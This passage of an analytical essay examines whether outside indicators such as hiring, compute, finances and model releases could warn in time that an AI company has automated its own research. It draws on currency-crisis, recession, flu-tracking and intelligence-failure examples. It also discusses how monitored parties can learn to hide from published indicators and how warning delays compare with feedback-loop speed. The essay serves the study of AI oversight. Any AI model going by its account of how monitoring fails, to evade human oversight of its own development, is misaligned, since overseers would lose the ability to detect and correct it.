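The third row comes from a doctoral student who, in 2025, expected AI to make contributions of this kind within one or two years. The fourth row would help distinguish an explosion from the expanding pie, a scenario in which progress is fast but people remain necessary.

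An observation can help decide between two views only if people on each side say beforehand how likely they think it is. Suppose the rapid-progress camp gives a 70% chance that a leading company will adopt a training method invented by AI before the end of 2027, and the plateau camp gives 10%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 7, and someone who began undecided should move to about 88% in favour of the rapid-progress view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 30 ÷ 90, and that person should drop to 25%. These numbers are invented, but real ones would be easy to collect. Either camp could still dispute whether the method was new or whether a person had supplied the main idea, so the question would need a precise definition and a neutral judge.

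The people who make the commitments would also have to accept a delay, because outsiders can run their own tests only on public models, and a company's best model may be months ahead of those. If a test of research judgement showed a plateau in public models, the plateau might already have ended inside the company.

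## How often would the alarm be false?

An estimate becomes an alarm once someone sets the threshold that triggers it. Chance alone will sometimes push the readings past any threshold, and when the event is rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones.

### An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate

The six invented indicators in the earlier example have an average shift of 0.8 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.4. If the analyst wants the alarm to sound in only 5% of the quarters when nothing has happened, the six readings have to average about +1.16 to set it off. The six readings of +1 in that example would not be enough.

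For a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above the usual combined score. If AI has taken over the research, the combined score rises by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the alarm catches only about 30% of real cases in any one quarter. With six independent indicators, it would catch about 62%.

How much to trust the alarm then depends on the base rate. If the base rate is 8%, the event is happening in 80 of every 1,000 readings. The alarm sounds in about 24 of those and in 46 of the other 920, so an alarm is right about 35% of the time. A sceptic who starts at 1% would expect 3 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so an alarm would be right about 6% of the time.

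Moving the level only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

| False-alarm rate per reading | Real cases caught | Alarm is right (8% base rate) | Alarm is right (1% base rate) | False alarms expected in 40 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 30% | 35% | 6% | 2 |
| 10% | 44% | 28% | 4% | 4 |
| 20% | 61% | 21% | 3% | 8 |

The last column uses 40 readings, the number an analyst would take by checking five companies every quarter for two years. If no company has automated its research, a 5% rate produces two false alarms on average. If the readings are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one.

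The false alarms would not be independent, since a new generation of chips could raise all five companies' readings in the same quarter. The average would still be two false alarms, but more two-year periods would have none. In others, several companies would set off the alarm at once, which many people would take as confirmation that the alarm was real.

All of this is based on invented numbers. Warning systems in other fields have real track records, and most did worse than their designers expected.

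### Currency crises

The system most similar to the six-indicator alarm comes from economics. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed tracking several monthly figures for a country and treating an extreme value of any of them as a signal that its currency may collapse within 24 months. They tested 15 figures, including exports, bank deposits and share prices. The threshold for each figure is a percentile of the country's own history, so credit growth might count as a signal only in the 20% of months when it was fastest.

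They graded each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, or the inverse of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is as common in calm times as before a crisis, and lower is better. Their best indicator, an exchange rate that had drifted far from its trend, scored 0.19, a likelihood ratio of about 5. Exports scored 0.42 and share prices 0.47. The invented six-indicator alarm scores about 0.16, slightly better than the best single indicator in a field with dozens of past crises to learn from.

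In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), Berg and Pattillo, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, first tried to reproduce these scores with the same countries and years. Twelve indicators had scored below 1 in the original work, but only eight did in theirs. The ratio for share prices rose from 0.47 to 1.81, which would make a fall in share prices a mild sign of safety. Part of the reason was that small revisions to the data and slightly different crisis dates changed the results a good deal.

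They then tested how well the system would have warned of the 1997 Asian crisis. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, combined the indicators by giving the less noisy ones more weight, and counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a crisis passed 25%. The table compares the months used to build the system with the next 20 months, across 23 countries.

| | Months used to build the system | New months |
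|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 41% | 25% |
| Calm months with an alarm | 15% | 15% |
| Months followed by a crisis | 18% | 27% |
| Alarms that were false | 63% | 63% |

The system became much worse at telling the two kinds of month apart, but the share of its alarms that were false stayed the same because crises had become more common. With an 8% base rate, about 13% of alarms would be correct from a system that told the months apart as well as this one did in the new months.

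With a stricter cutoff of 50%, only one in six alarms was false, but the system caught only 4% of the pre-crisis months. During 1996 the estimated risk stayed below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia, which both had crises the next year, but was above 30% for Brazil, which did not. The system still did better than guessing, unlike two rival models. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* also found that the method anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well, though it had several weaknesses.

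The drop from 41% to 25% shows how much of a warning system's apparent skill can come from fitting the past, even with about 70 crises to fit. There are no past cases of automated AI research to fit, so the alarm's hit rate is a guess. Currency crises are harder to predict in one respect, because investors who read a warning may sell and bring on the crisis, whereas outsiders' fears about AI do not cause a laboratory to automate its research.

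### Recessions from 2022 to 2024

American recessions offer better data. There have been 15 since 1929, and a committee of economists eventually decides when each one began. Three well-known indicators pointed to a recession between 2022 and 2024, but the committee has not declared one since the pandemic.

The Leading Economic Index, which combines ten series such as building permits, share prices and new claims for unemployment benefit, was the first to do so. According to Reuters (2024), it signalled a coming recession from the summer of 2022 until February 2024, when it had fallen for 23 months in a row. It signalled one again around September 2025. In August 2026, its publisher, The Conference Board (2026), expected the economy to keep growing, led by business investment in AI.

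The yield curve compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Short-term rates are usually lower, and when they rise above long-term rates, traders probably expect a recession. This happened in late October 2022. Recessions had followed earlier reversals by about 11 months on average, but three years later the economy was still growing, Xie reported in *The bond market's favorite recession signal is on the fritz*. In mid-2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model still put the chance of a recession by June 2025 at about 56%, according to NBC Los Angeles.

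Campbell Harvey, the economist who identified the pattern in the 1980s, pointed out that the yield curve had predicted the last eight recessions, and said that eight correct signals out of nine was pretty good. That is a good record, but nine cases is a small sample. Adding a false signal from the mid-1960s makes it eight out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

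The third indicator, the Sahm rule, uses unemployment alone. It triggers when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) records that it triggered by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960 and gave one clear false alarm, in November 1976. It triggered again in July 2024, at 0.53 points, but its creator, Claudia Sahm, did not think a recession had begun. Fortune (2024) reported her argument that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were raising measured unemployment by adding people to the workforce. Growth in the workforce had helped trigger the rule, just as an AI company's growth can raise its chip purchases without research automation.

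Even after 2024, the Sahm rule had been right nine times out of eleven, far better than the 35% of the six-indicator alarm. It does better even though recessions are rare. Fifteen in 97 years is about 4% a quarter, half the believer's base rate. The rule works because unemployment hardly ever rises that fast in good times. It caught every recession and gave two false alarms in some 260 quarters, a false-alarm rate below 1%. An external indicator of AI research automation would need similarly few false alarms and misses to be trusted alone, and none of the known ones comes close.

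The failure of so many rules at once matters more than any single failure. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, Michaillat (2025) built 95,832 indicators by processing unemployment and job-vacancy figures in different ways. Of these, 1,521 could be turned into a rule that caught all 15 recessions up to 2021 with no false alarms. About a third of those rules then gave false alarms during the slowdown of 2023 and 2024. One of them was the rule that Michaillat's own procedure would have chosen at every test since 1995, which put the probability of a recession at 100% in July 2024.

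Michaillat also compared 34 ways of choosing among the perfect rules. The seven that favoured the earliest first warnings were the seven worst on unseen data. The rule with the earliest warnings of all would have given an average recession probability of about 96% over the two years of the slowdown. Designers of an alarm for AI research will also be tempted to favour early warnings, because a late one may be useless.

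The comparison with recession forecasting makes an AI warning look too reliable in one way, because economists can use the 15 recessions on record to discard indicators that failed, and AI forecasters have no such record. It may also make the warning look less reliable than it would be, because recession forecasters in 2022 faced an unusual economy, just out of a pandemic, with steep interest-rate rises and heavy government spending. But a period in which AI companies triple their revenue in a year is hardly normal either.

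### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched a service that used search queries to estimate how many Americans had flu. It was faster than the official count from doctors' offices, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled and published one or two weeks late. To build it, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the best matches. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match by chance. Searches about high-school basketball tracked the flu closely because both peak in winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand.

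Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine-flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google revised the service, which then began to overestimate flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues) reports that it estimated more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in the 2012–13 season, and that it had also overestimated the season before. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

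One likely cause was that Google had started to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes increased the number of flu-related searches without any increase in flu. AI companies can also distort an indicator without trying to hide anything. When Anthropic rewrites its job adverts or its usage limits for commercial reasons, an indicator built on the old pattern starts to drift.

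A simple forecast from CDC figures that were already weeks old had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for the search data. Combining the two cut the error to 0.232. For AI research, the equivalent of the old CDC figures is whatever the companies last published, such as the share of Anthropic's research work at level four, carried forward along its trend. An outside alarm should beat that forecast before anyone relies on it, and would probably work best as a correction to it.

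The CDC published the true flu figure every week, so anyone could measure the flu service's error and fix it. An alarm for AI research would have no such figure to check against, so if it drifted in the same way, it might stay wrong for years before anyone could show it.

### Iraq and India

Intelligence agencies are closer to the position of someone watching an AI company. Both have few cases, partial evidence and a subject that may not want to be watched.

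In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the March 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The CIA had not been able to question him, and his account had reached Washington in many separate reports, which made it look like a large body of evidence.

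The agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and their anxiety not to do so again lowered the threshold for the next alarm. Because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, analysts could treat a search that found nothing as a sign of good concealment. If analysts would reach the same conclusion whether a site was clean or dirty, the inspection result has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

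As with Curveball, assessments of AI companies could mistake one source for several, even if nobody means to deceive. Five reports on a company's computing power may all start from one Epoch AI estimate. The comparison is weaker for the base rate. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so suspicion had a historical basis, while the starting probability for full research automation comes only from forecasts.

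US agencies made the opposite error in May 1998, when they gave no warning of India's nuclear tests. American satellites had spotted preparations at the same desert site in late 1995, and American diplomats had confronted the Indian government with the evidence. India did not test then, but its engineers learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by morning. The party that won that spring's election had also openly promised to give India nuclear weapons, but American analysts discounted the promise.

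Publishing a list of external indicators for AI research automation teaches the companies the same lesson. India's case is also a reason to take declared intentions seriously, such as OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. A quarter without an alarm should provide very little reassurance in any case. In the six-indicator example, it lowers the estimate only from 8% to 6%.

Misses would be harder to detect for AI than for nuclear tests. Seismometers around the world register a nuclear test, so everyone knew about the miss within hours. But a company could cross a threshold in automating its research without anyone outside ever learning the date, so outsiders could not count the alarm's misses.

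### Where to set the threshold

There is no reason for the false-alarm rate to be 5%. The right level depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds and what it costs them to be wrong. Call the cost of acting wrongly *C* and the benefit of acting rightly *B*. If the probability that the event is happening is *p*, acting brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which works out as:

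*act when p > C ÷ (C + B)*

If sending a company a letter with ten detailed questions wastes one unit of time when the alarm is false and brings 19 units of benefit when it is true, the letter is worth sending once the probability of a true alarm exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. An emergency halt to a company's training runs might do as much harm after a false alarm as good after a true one, which would put the threshold at 50%. The 2002 estimate on Iraq might have justified tougher inspections at a probability far too low to justify a war.

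By the formula, the six-indicator alarm moves an initial estimate of 8% to 35% when it sounds and to 6% when it stays quiet. It therefore changes decisions only about actions with thresholds between 6% and 35%. Actions with lower thresholds are worth taking even if it stays quiet, and those with higher thresholds aren't worth taking even if it sounds.

For the sceptic who starts at 1%, the corresponding range runs from 0.7% to just under 6%. The two ranges do not overlap, so there is no action on which the alarm would change both people's minds. After an alarm, the sceptic is about as worried as the believer is in a quiet quarter. A government that includes both kinds of people will have trouble agreeing on a response, however well the alarm works.

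An analyst can also set the alarm level to suit the action. For an action with a 10% threshold, the believer should sound the alarm whenever the six readings average at least about +0.55. The alarm would then catch about 64% of real cases and sound falsely in about 22% of quiet quarters. For an action with a 50% threshold, the readings would have to average at least about +1.9, and the alarm would catch only 6% of real cases. Weak indicators can therefore support actions with low thresholds fairly well, but they almost never justify actions with high thresholds.

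In 2024, Employ America, a policy group, argued that the Federal Reserve should cut interest rates even if the unemployment rules for detecting recessions were wrong this time, because the Fed's job is to manage risks and unemployment had risen in a way that usually goes with recession. The group added that people who build these rules try to avoid any false positives, which leaves some risk of recession even when a rule has not triggered. Such a rule may help policymakers respond to a recession but is a poor tool for preventing one.

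*B* and *C* are harder to estimate than the formula is to use. *C* grows with each false alarm, because officials who have responded to two false alarms will be slower to respond to a third alarm. *B* depends on whether anything useful can still be done. The record can also be misleading, because a warning that leads people to prevent the event looks false afterwards. Berg and Pattillo note that a government may act on a signal and so avoid a currency crisis. Similarly, if an alarm led an AI company to slow its automation, critics could cite the quiet year that followed as proof that the alarm had been wrong.

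### A second look

The best way to handle false alarms is to keep the first response small. Suppose the six-indicator alarm triggers only a closer look by people with better access to the company, and that this look confirms 80% of real cases and 10% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is 8. After the first alarm the odds are about 0.53, a probability of 35%. If the closer look confirms the alarm, multiplying by 8 gives odds of about 4.2, or 81%.

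| | Alarm alone | Alarm, then a closer look that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the event is happening (8% base rate) | 35% | 81% |
| Probability the event is happening (1% base rate) | 6% | 33% |
| Real cases caught | 30% | 24% |
| False alarms expected in 40 readings | 2 | 0.2 |

The sceptic reaches 33%, which is high enough to justify many actions. But two checks miss more cases than one, and the combined system catches only 24% of real cases. Because the closer look removes most false alarms, the first stage can be made more sensitive. If it sounds falsely in 20% of quarters, it catches 61% of real cases, and the two stages together catch 49%. A confirmed alarm is still right about 68% of the time. This would mean about eight unnecessary closer looks over the 40 readings, which is reasonable if each takes a few weeks of work but too many if each needs a full investigation.

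If the first closer inspection finds nothing, the probability drops from 35% to about 10%, slightly above where it began. That alone isn't enough reason to take the company off the watch list.

These gains depend on the second stage using different evidence. In August 2024, economists could check the Sahm rule's alarm against figures that did not come from the unemployment rate. The Congressional Research Service doubted the alarm because the economy had grown at 2.8% in the second quarter and layoffs were below their pre-pandemic level. By contrast, the analysts who re-examined the evidence for Iraq's mobile laboratories were often rereading reports from the same source, Curveball. If a closer look at an AI company only reviewed the same chip estimates more carefully, its likelihood ratio might be 2 instead of 8, and a confirmed alarm would be right about half the time.

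An 80% hit rate with 10% false alarms may also be optimistic. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic did not settle whether the company had crossed its threshold. A closer look would probably do better on a broad question, such as whether AI now runs most experiments without people, than on whether progress is 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast as before.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which answer would matter. Anthropic has a threshold for the overall pace of improvement, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which the automation figures they publish would trigger limits. When Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its research work, it did not say whether 26%, or even 60%, would call for a response.

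The omission reflects a real difficulty. One of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. A company could pass 50% on some scale harmlessly, or start a feedback loop at 40%. The audit paper instead proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. Work on that piece would stop if they could not. A false alarm would only delay the team while it studied its own work, so by the formula the threshold can be low.

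By the same reasoning, companies could attach modest consequences to the figures they already publish. A company could promise to admit outside evaluators once AI leads half of its research work. That threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but a wrong choice would lead to little more than an unnecessary visit.

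## Would the warning arrive before the feedback loop had run?

Even a correct alarm that a company has handed its research over to AI is of little use if it arrives after the important decisions. The *warning lag* is the time from the event to the moment a decision-maker hears a credible alarm. In that time, the event has to leave a trace, and somebody has to record the trace, publish it and work out what it means. Then the decision-maker has to believe the result.

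### How old the evidence is when it arrives

Two changes in 2025 and 2026 took months to become public. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Its evaluators started work in August 2026 and took eleven weeks, and their conclusion became public in November, about 13 months after the change began. OpenAI's pretraining loss departed from its earlier trend around February 2026. OpenAI published the curve nine months later, and METR analysed it within the same month. Some of this delay was unavoidable, since nobody can tell a new trend from one unusually good model until several more models have followed. But analysis took weeks in one case and days in the other, and for much of the remaining time the data was held inside a company.

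Outsiders can count a company's job adverts without its permission, but external indicators have their own delays. Company accounts are among the slowest. British law gives a private company nine months after the end of its financial year to file them, so a change in January may stay hidden until September of the following year. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied four AI developers, including the London-based Google DeepMind. In August 2025, when it was written, its newest DeepMind accounts covered 2023. Its headcount figures, from the financial data company PitchBook, were roughly annual and did not separate researchers from other staff.

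The most informative figures about automation also tend to come late. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which is a doubling about every four weeks. Outsiders learned of this rise from a product launch post after it had happened. Estimates of computing efficiency, probably the best external sign of a speed-up, are older still. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on the computing used to train models since 2024, so their September 2026 calculation uses a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

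| Indicator | What outsiders can see quickly | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center power | Construction, sometimes two years before the chips run | What the chips are doing, which satellite images never show |
| Serving capacity | New usage limits and prices, the same day | The split between customers and internal use: up to six months in OpenAI's case |
| Hiring | Job adverts, within a day | Total headcount: up to a year |
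| Publications | Labels on AI-written public code, the same day | Companies' own measurements: about a month for Anthropic's August automation figure, nine months for OpenAI's loss |
| Finance | Listed companies' accounts, some weeks after the quarter ends | A private British company's accounts: 9 to 21 months |
| Model releases | Test scores of public models, within days or weeks | Internal models: at least three weeks for OpenAI's Astra. Training computing: up to two years |

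The delays are rough, because the same-day and within-days entries are judgements and the longer ones mostly come from single cases. The pattern is probably more reliable than any one number. Ordinary growth can explain nearly everything in the quick column, and most of the figures that could distinguish growth from automation are in the slow column. An analyst who waits only for listed companies' accounts might work with data two months old, but one who wants to know how a company divides its computing may wait half a year or more.

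### How fast the loop could run

Whether such delays matter depends on how fast the feedback loop runs. Forethought explains the loop with a simplified model in which all AI research consists of writing papers. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Because ideas get harder to find, the next doubling takes more papers.

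Suppose the workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and just over 1.1 months, and keep getting shorter. Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Physical limits would stop it earlier, but nobody knows how much earlier.

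Forethought uses one number, *r*, the returns to software research, to summarise whether a growing workforce can make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. It is the number of times software effectiveness doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. Each doubling of effectiveness takes as long as the last if *r* is 1, longer if *r* is below 1, and less time if *r* is above 1.

Suppose a company has just automated all of its research and its software now doubles in effectiveness in a month. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 300 days. With *r* at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and five take about 73 days. At the pace Forethought estimated for 2025, one doubling every six months or so, five would take two and a half years. So even a loop that slows with each doubling could produce two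 and a half years of software progress in ten months, at a time when AI was already as good at research as people.

The evidence on *r* is thin. In image recognition, where the data are best, researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought guessed 1 to 4 for AI software in general, then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed stock of chips, which puts the tipping point well inside the range. Chan and colleagues use newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, but in two of the three the uncertainty range extends below 1. They also warn that these estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make the estimates too high. Leaving out improvements made after the main training run would make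 them too low.

Chan and colleagues use their central estimates to project the pace of progress after full automation, starting from a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling raises the pace by about 31%, so the next takes about 76% as long. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at the old pace takes five weeks. The same figures imply that the pace doubles after about nine and a half months and triples after about twelve and a half.

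### A threefold speed-up as a danger level

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, proposes that companies treat AI as very dangerous once it could make their software progress three times as fast as in 2020 to 2023. If the computing needed to train a given model had been halving every year, it would then halve every four months. That is an eightfold gain in a year, which the note compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without any extra computing.

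If computing and algorithms normally contribute equally to AI progress, then by Cotra's arithmetic, tripling the pace of software progress only doubles the overall pace. That is roughly the speed-up METR found at Anthropic, so Anthropic may already be near Forethought's danger level. The comparison is loose, since METR measured well-specified tasks and used a later baseline. Forethought also expected a threefold speed-up to require AI to do more than 75% of research tasks, but Anthropic reported that AI led only 26% of its research work in August. Either METR's estimate is too high, or hiring and other factors caused more of the speed-up, or a company can reach this speed with much less automation than Forethought assumed.

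The note suggests that companies treat a twofold software speed-up as an early warning, and pause development unless they have strong safeguards. To avoid reacting to a lucky streak, a company would look for three years' worth of progress in 18 months. If the pace jumped overnight to three times normal, the company would take nine months to reach that threshold. Forethought would accept a shorter test, one year's worth in six months, if AI was very probably the cause. After the same jump, that test would take three months. These delays assume that the company measures its own progress perfectly, so an outsider should expect to take longer.

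### Would computing power hold the loop back?

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their tests.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as computing. When it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing, for example through more careful choice of experiments. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Whitfill and Wu show that, below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They think this is fairly implausible, because if ideas did become easier to find, progress could explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

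One study tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. Its basic model gives an elasticity of about 2.6, meaning that when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, companies use about 2.6% more computing per researcher. On that estimate, a shortage of computing would not stop the feedback loop.

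Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Based on how many experiments of that size a company can afford, it gives an elasticity of about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. If so, extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what kind of experiment researchers need.

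Neither estimate should carry much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing, so they took a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments used 90% of research and development computing and final training runs used 10%. The gap is large, though the sources may define training differently.

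Forethought's main reply to the computing objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an experiment the size of GPT-3 could run on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run one. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvement makes the largest training runs more powerful, so if experiments must keep up with those runs, the company can run no more experiments than before.

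The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the behaviour of large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But the ability to extrapolate would change Whitfill and Wu's result only if it kept improving as models grew, which automated researchers might or might not achieve.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some of those advances work only at ever larger scales, progress would slow when the number of chips stopped growing. They also note an explanation more favorable to continued progress, that companies looked for algorithms suited to large models because they knew they would soon have more chips.

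*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers human labor, rather than chips, as the limit on research. It models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. Better technology can make AI researchers cheaper to run, and can also reduce the number of tasks that only humans can do. If it only made AI researchers cheaper, the human tasks would eventually limit the speed of research, however many AI researchers a company ran. The model deliberately omits the computing used for experiments, so it cannot show whether human labor or computing would limit research sooner.

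Training time may also slow the feedback loop. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time* and shows that it limits how explosive the loop can be. If every new model takes three months to train, a company gets four generations a year. Each generation may bring a larger improvement than the last, but progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any particular date, a possibility that the usual equations leave out.

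Companies could shorten the training cycle. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could use to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Companies could also improve an existing model through further training or better tools instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these methods can go.

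If the sceptics are right that computing or training time holds the feedback loop back, a late warning does less harm. But none of the evidence is strong enough to plan on, and in Forethought's example with *r* at 0.7, a loop that eventually dies out still moves very fast for most of a year.

### How long an alarm takes to build up

Even with perfectly fresh data, weak indicators take time to add up to an alarm. An analyst can keep a running score, adding the logarithm of each quarter's likelihood ratio and resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below. If AI has taken over the research, the score tends to climb. If it hasn't, the score keeps dropping back to zero. The alarm sounds when the score passes a chosen level, and a higher level means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. A rough formula for the average wait is:

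*delay ≈ ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading*

The information per reading is how much the score climbs in an average quarter while the event is happening. For the six invented indicators used earlier, it is 0.64, which is half the square of their combined strength of 1.13. If the analyst accepts one false alarm in ten years, there are 40 quarterly readings between false alarms. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.7, and dividing that by 0.64 gives a delay of about 5.8 quarters, or 17 months. At three times the ordinary pace, a company would make over four years of software progress in that time. With monthly readings of equal quality, there would be 120 readings between false alarms, and the delay would be about 7.5 months.

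The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and here it overestimates the delay. An analyst who judged each quarter alone, at the same false-alarm rate, would wait only about 15 months on average, and the running score should be faster. The score often drops back to zero in quiet times, so a threshold of about 2.1, rather than 3.7, is enough to limit false alarms to one in ten years. A closer approximation gives a delay of about 11 months with quarterly readings and 5 months with monthly ones.

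The table uses the closer approximation for quarterly readings of one company.

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Ordinary software progress in that time, at a threefold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 6 months | About a year and a half |
| 5 years | 9 months | Just over two years |
| 10 years | 11 months | Nearly three years |
| 25 years | 15 months | Nearly four years |

Accepting a false alarm every two and a half years instead of every ten shortens the delay before a warning by only about five months. If the analyst watches five companies and still wants only one false alarm every ten years overall, they can allow each company only one every 50 years, and the delay rises to about 18 months.

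Most of the assumptions behind these numbers are generous. The calculation treats readings from successive quarters as independent, which real readings would not be. Monthly readings would suffer most from this, because twelve readings of the same slowly changing quantity provide far less evidence than twelve independent ones. Many of the useful figures don't appear monthly. The calculation also assumes that the data arrive without delay and that the analyst knows how far the indicators shift, which nobody has measured.

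The assumption that the full shift in the indicators appears in the first quarter and then stays constant has the opposite effect. If a feedback loop were running, the shift might grow as the company changed its spending, which would make the later readings much easier to interpret.

In Chan and colleagues' central case, if a company automated all of its research and the alarm sounded 11 months later, progress would by then be about two and a half times as fast as at the start. If the data took another two months to appear and people with access then spent eleven weeks on a closer look, the decision-maker would get a confirmed warning after about 16 months, when progress would be about six times as fast as at the start.

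In this model, the first 11 months produce only about 15 months of progress at the old pace, but the next four or five months produce as much again. A delay near the end therefore allows far more progress than the same delay at the start. Agreeing in advance to give evaluators access within days of an alarm might help more than improving the indicators.

### When the last human task goes

The calculation so far counts time from full automation and assumes a smooth approach to it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the approach may not be smooth. AI could do nearly all of the research while one human activity, such as setting its direction, still limits the pace. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically, yet measures of automation would barely change.

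Suppose a research project takes 40 weeks. Researchers spend 20 of them deciding what to try and what the results mean, and 20 on nineteen other kinds of task. AI then learns to do those nineteen kinds 20 times as fast. The project now takes 21 weeks, and AI does 95% of the kinds of task. When AI learns to make the decisions just as quickly, the project takes two weeks. The automated share has risen by five percentage points, while the speed-up has gone from about 1.9 times to 20. In practice, waiting for experiments would make the jump smaller, but the share of automated tasks would still be a poor guide to its size.

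External indicators could even point the wrong way just before the jump, since a company has good reason to hire more researchers while human judgement is the bottleneck. An analyst watching for a fall in research staff would see a rise until the last task was automated, and staff numbers might not fall for months after that. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that many of their proposed measures are lagging indicators, so the time left to intervene may have shrunk considerably when those measures start to look worrying.

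The jump might be more gradual than this. AI could take over judgement in small steps, doing well on routine choices long before it could set a research agenda. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared people's and Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 did better than the person half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that judgement is gradually becoming less of a bottleneck. But use could still change suddenly if a company waited until AI was clearly better than its senior researchers and then handed over many decisions at once.

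Forethought's early-warning level has the same weakness. If progress jumps from a little above normal to more than three times normal, the warning comes hardly any time before the danger. The note therefore adds a test that doesn't depend on speed. A company would give each new model ten research tasks to do on its own. The tasks would be chosen so that a model failing more than half of them could not plausibly triple the pace of software progress. Outsiders could run a similar test, but only on models they can use.

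### The slow run-up

Outsiders have the best chance of giving useful warning before the last bottleneck is removed, while each new capability still takes months to change how a company works. But the six-indicator alarm would work poorly in that period, because heavy automation in 2026 hardly moved spending or hiring. If automation shifts each indicator by 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.8, and the alarm is set to allow one false alarm in ten years, the running score takes about four years on average to trigger it, and the whole run-up could be over by then.

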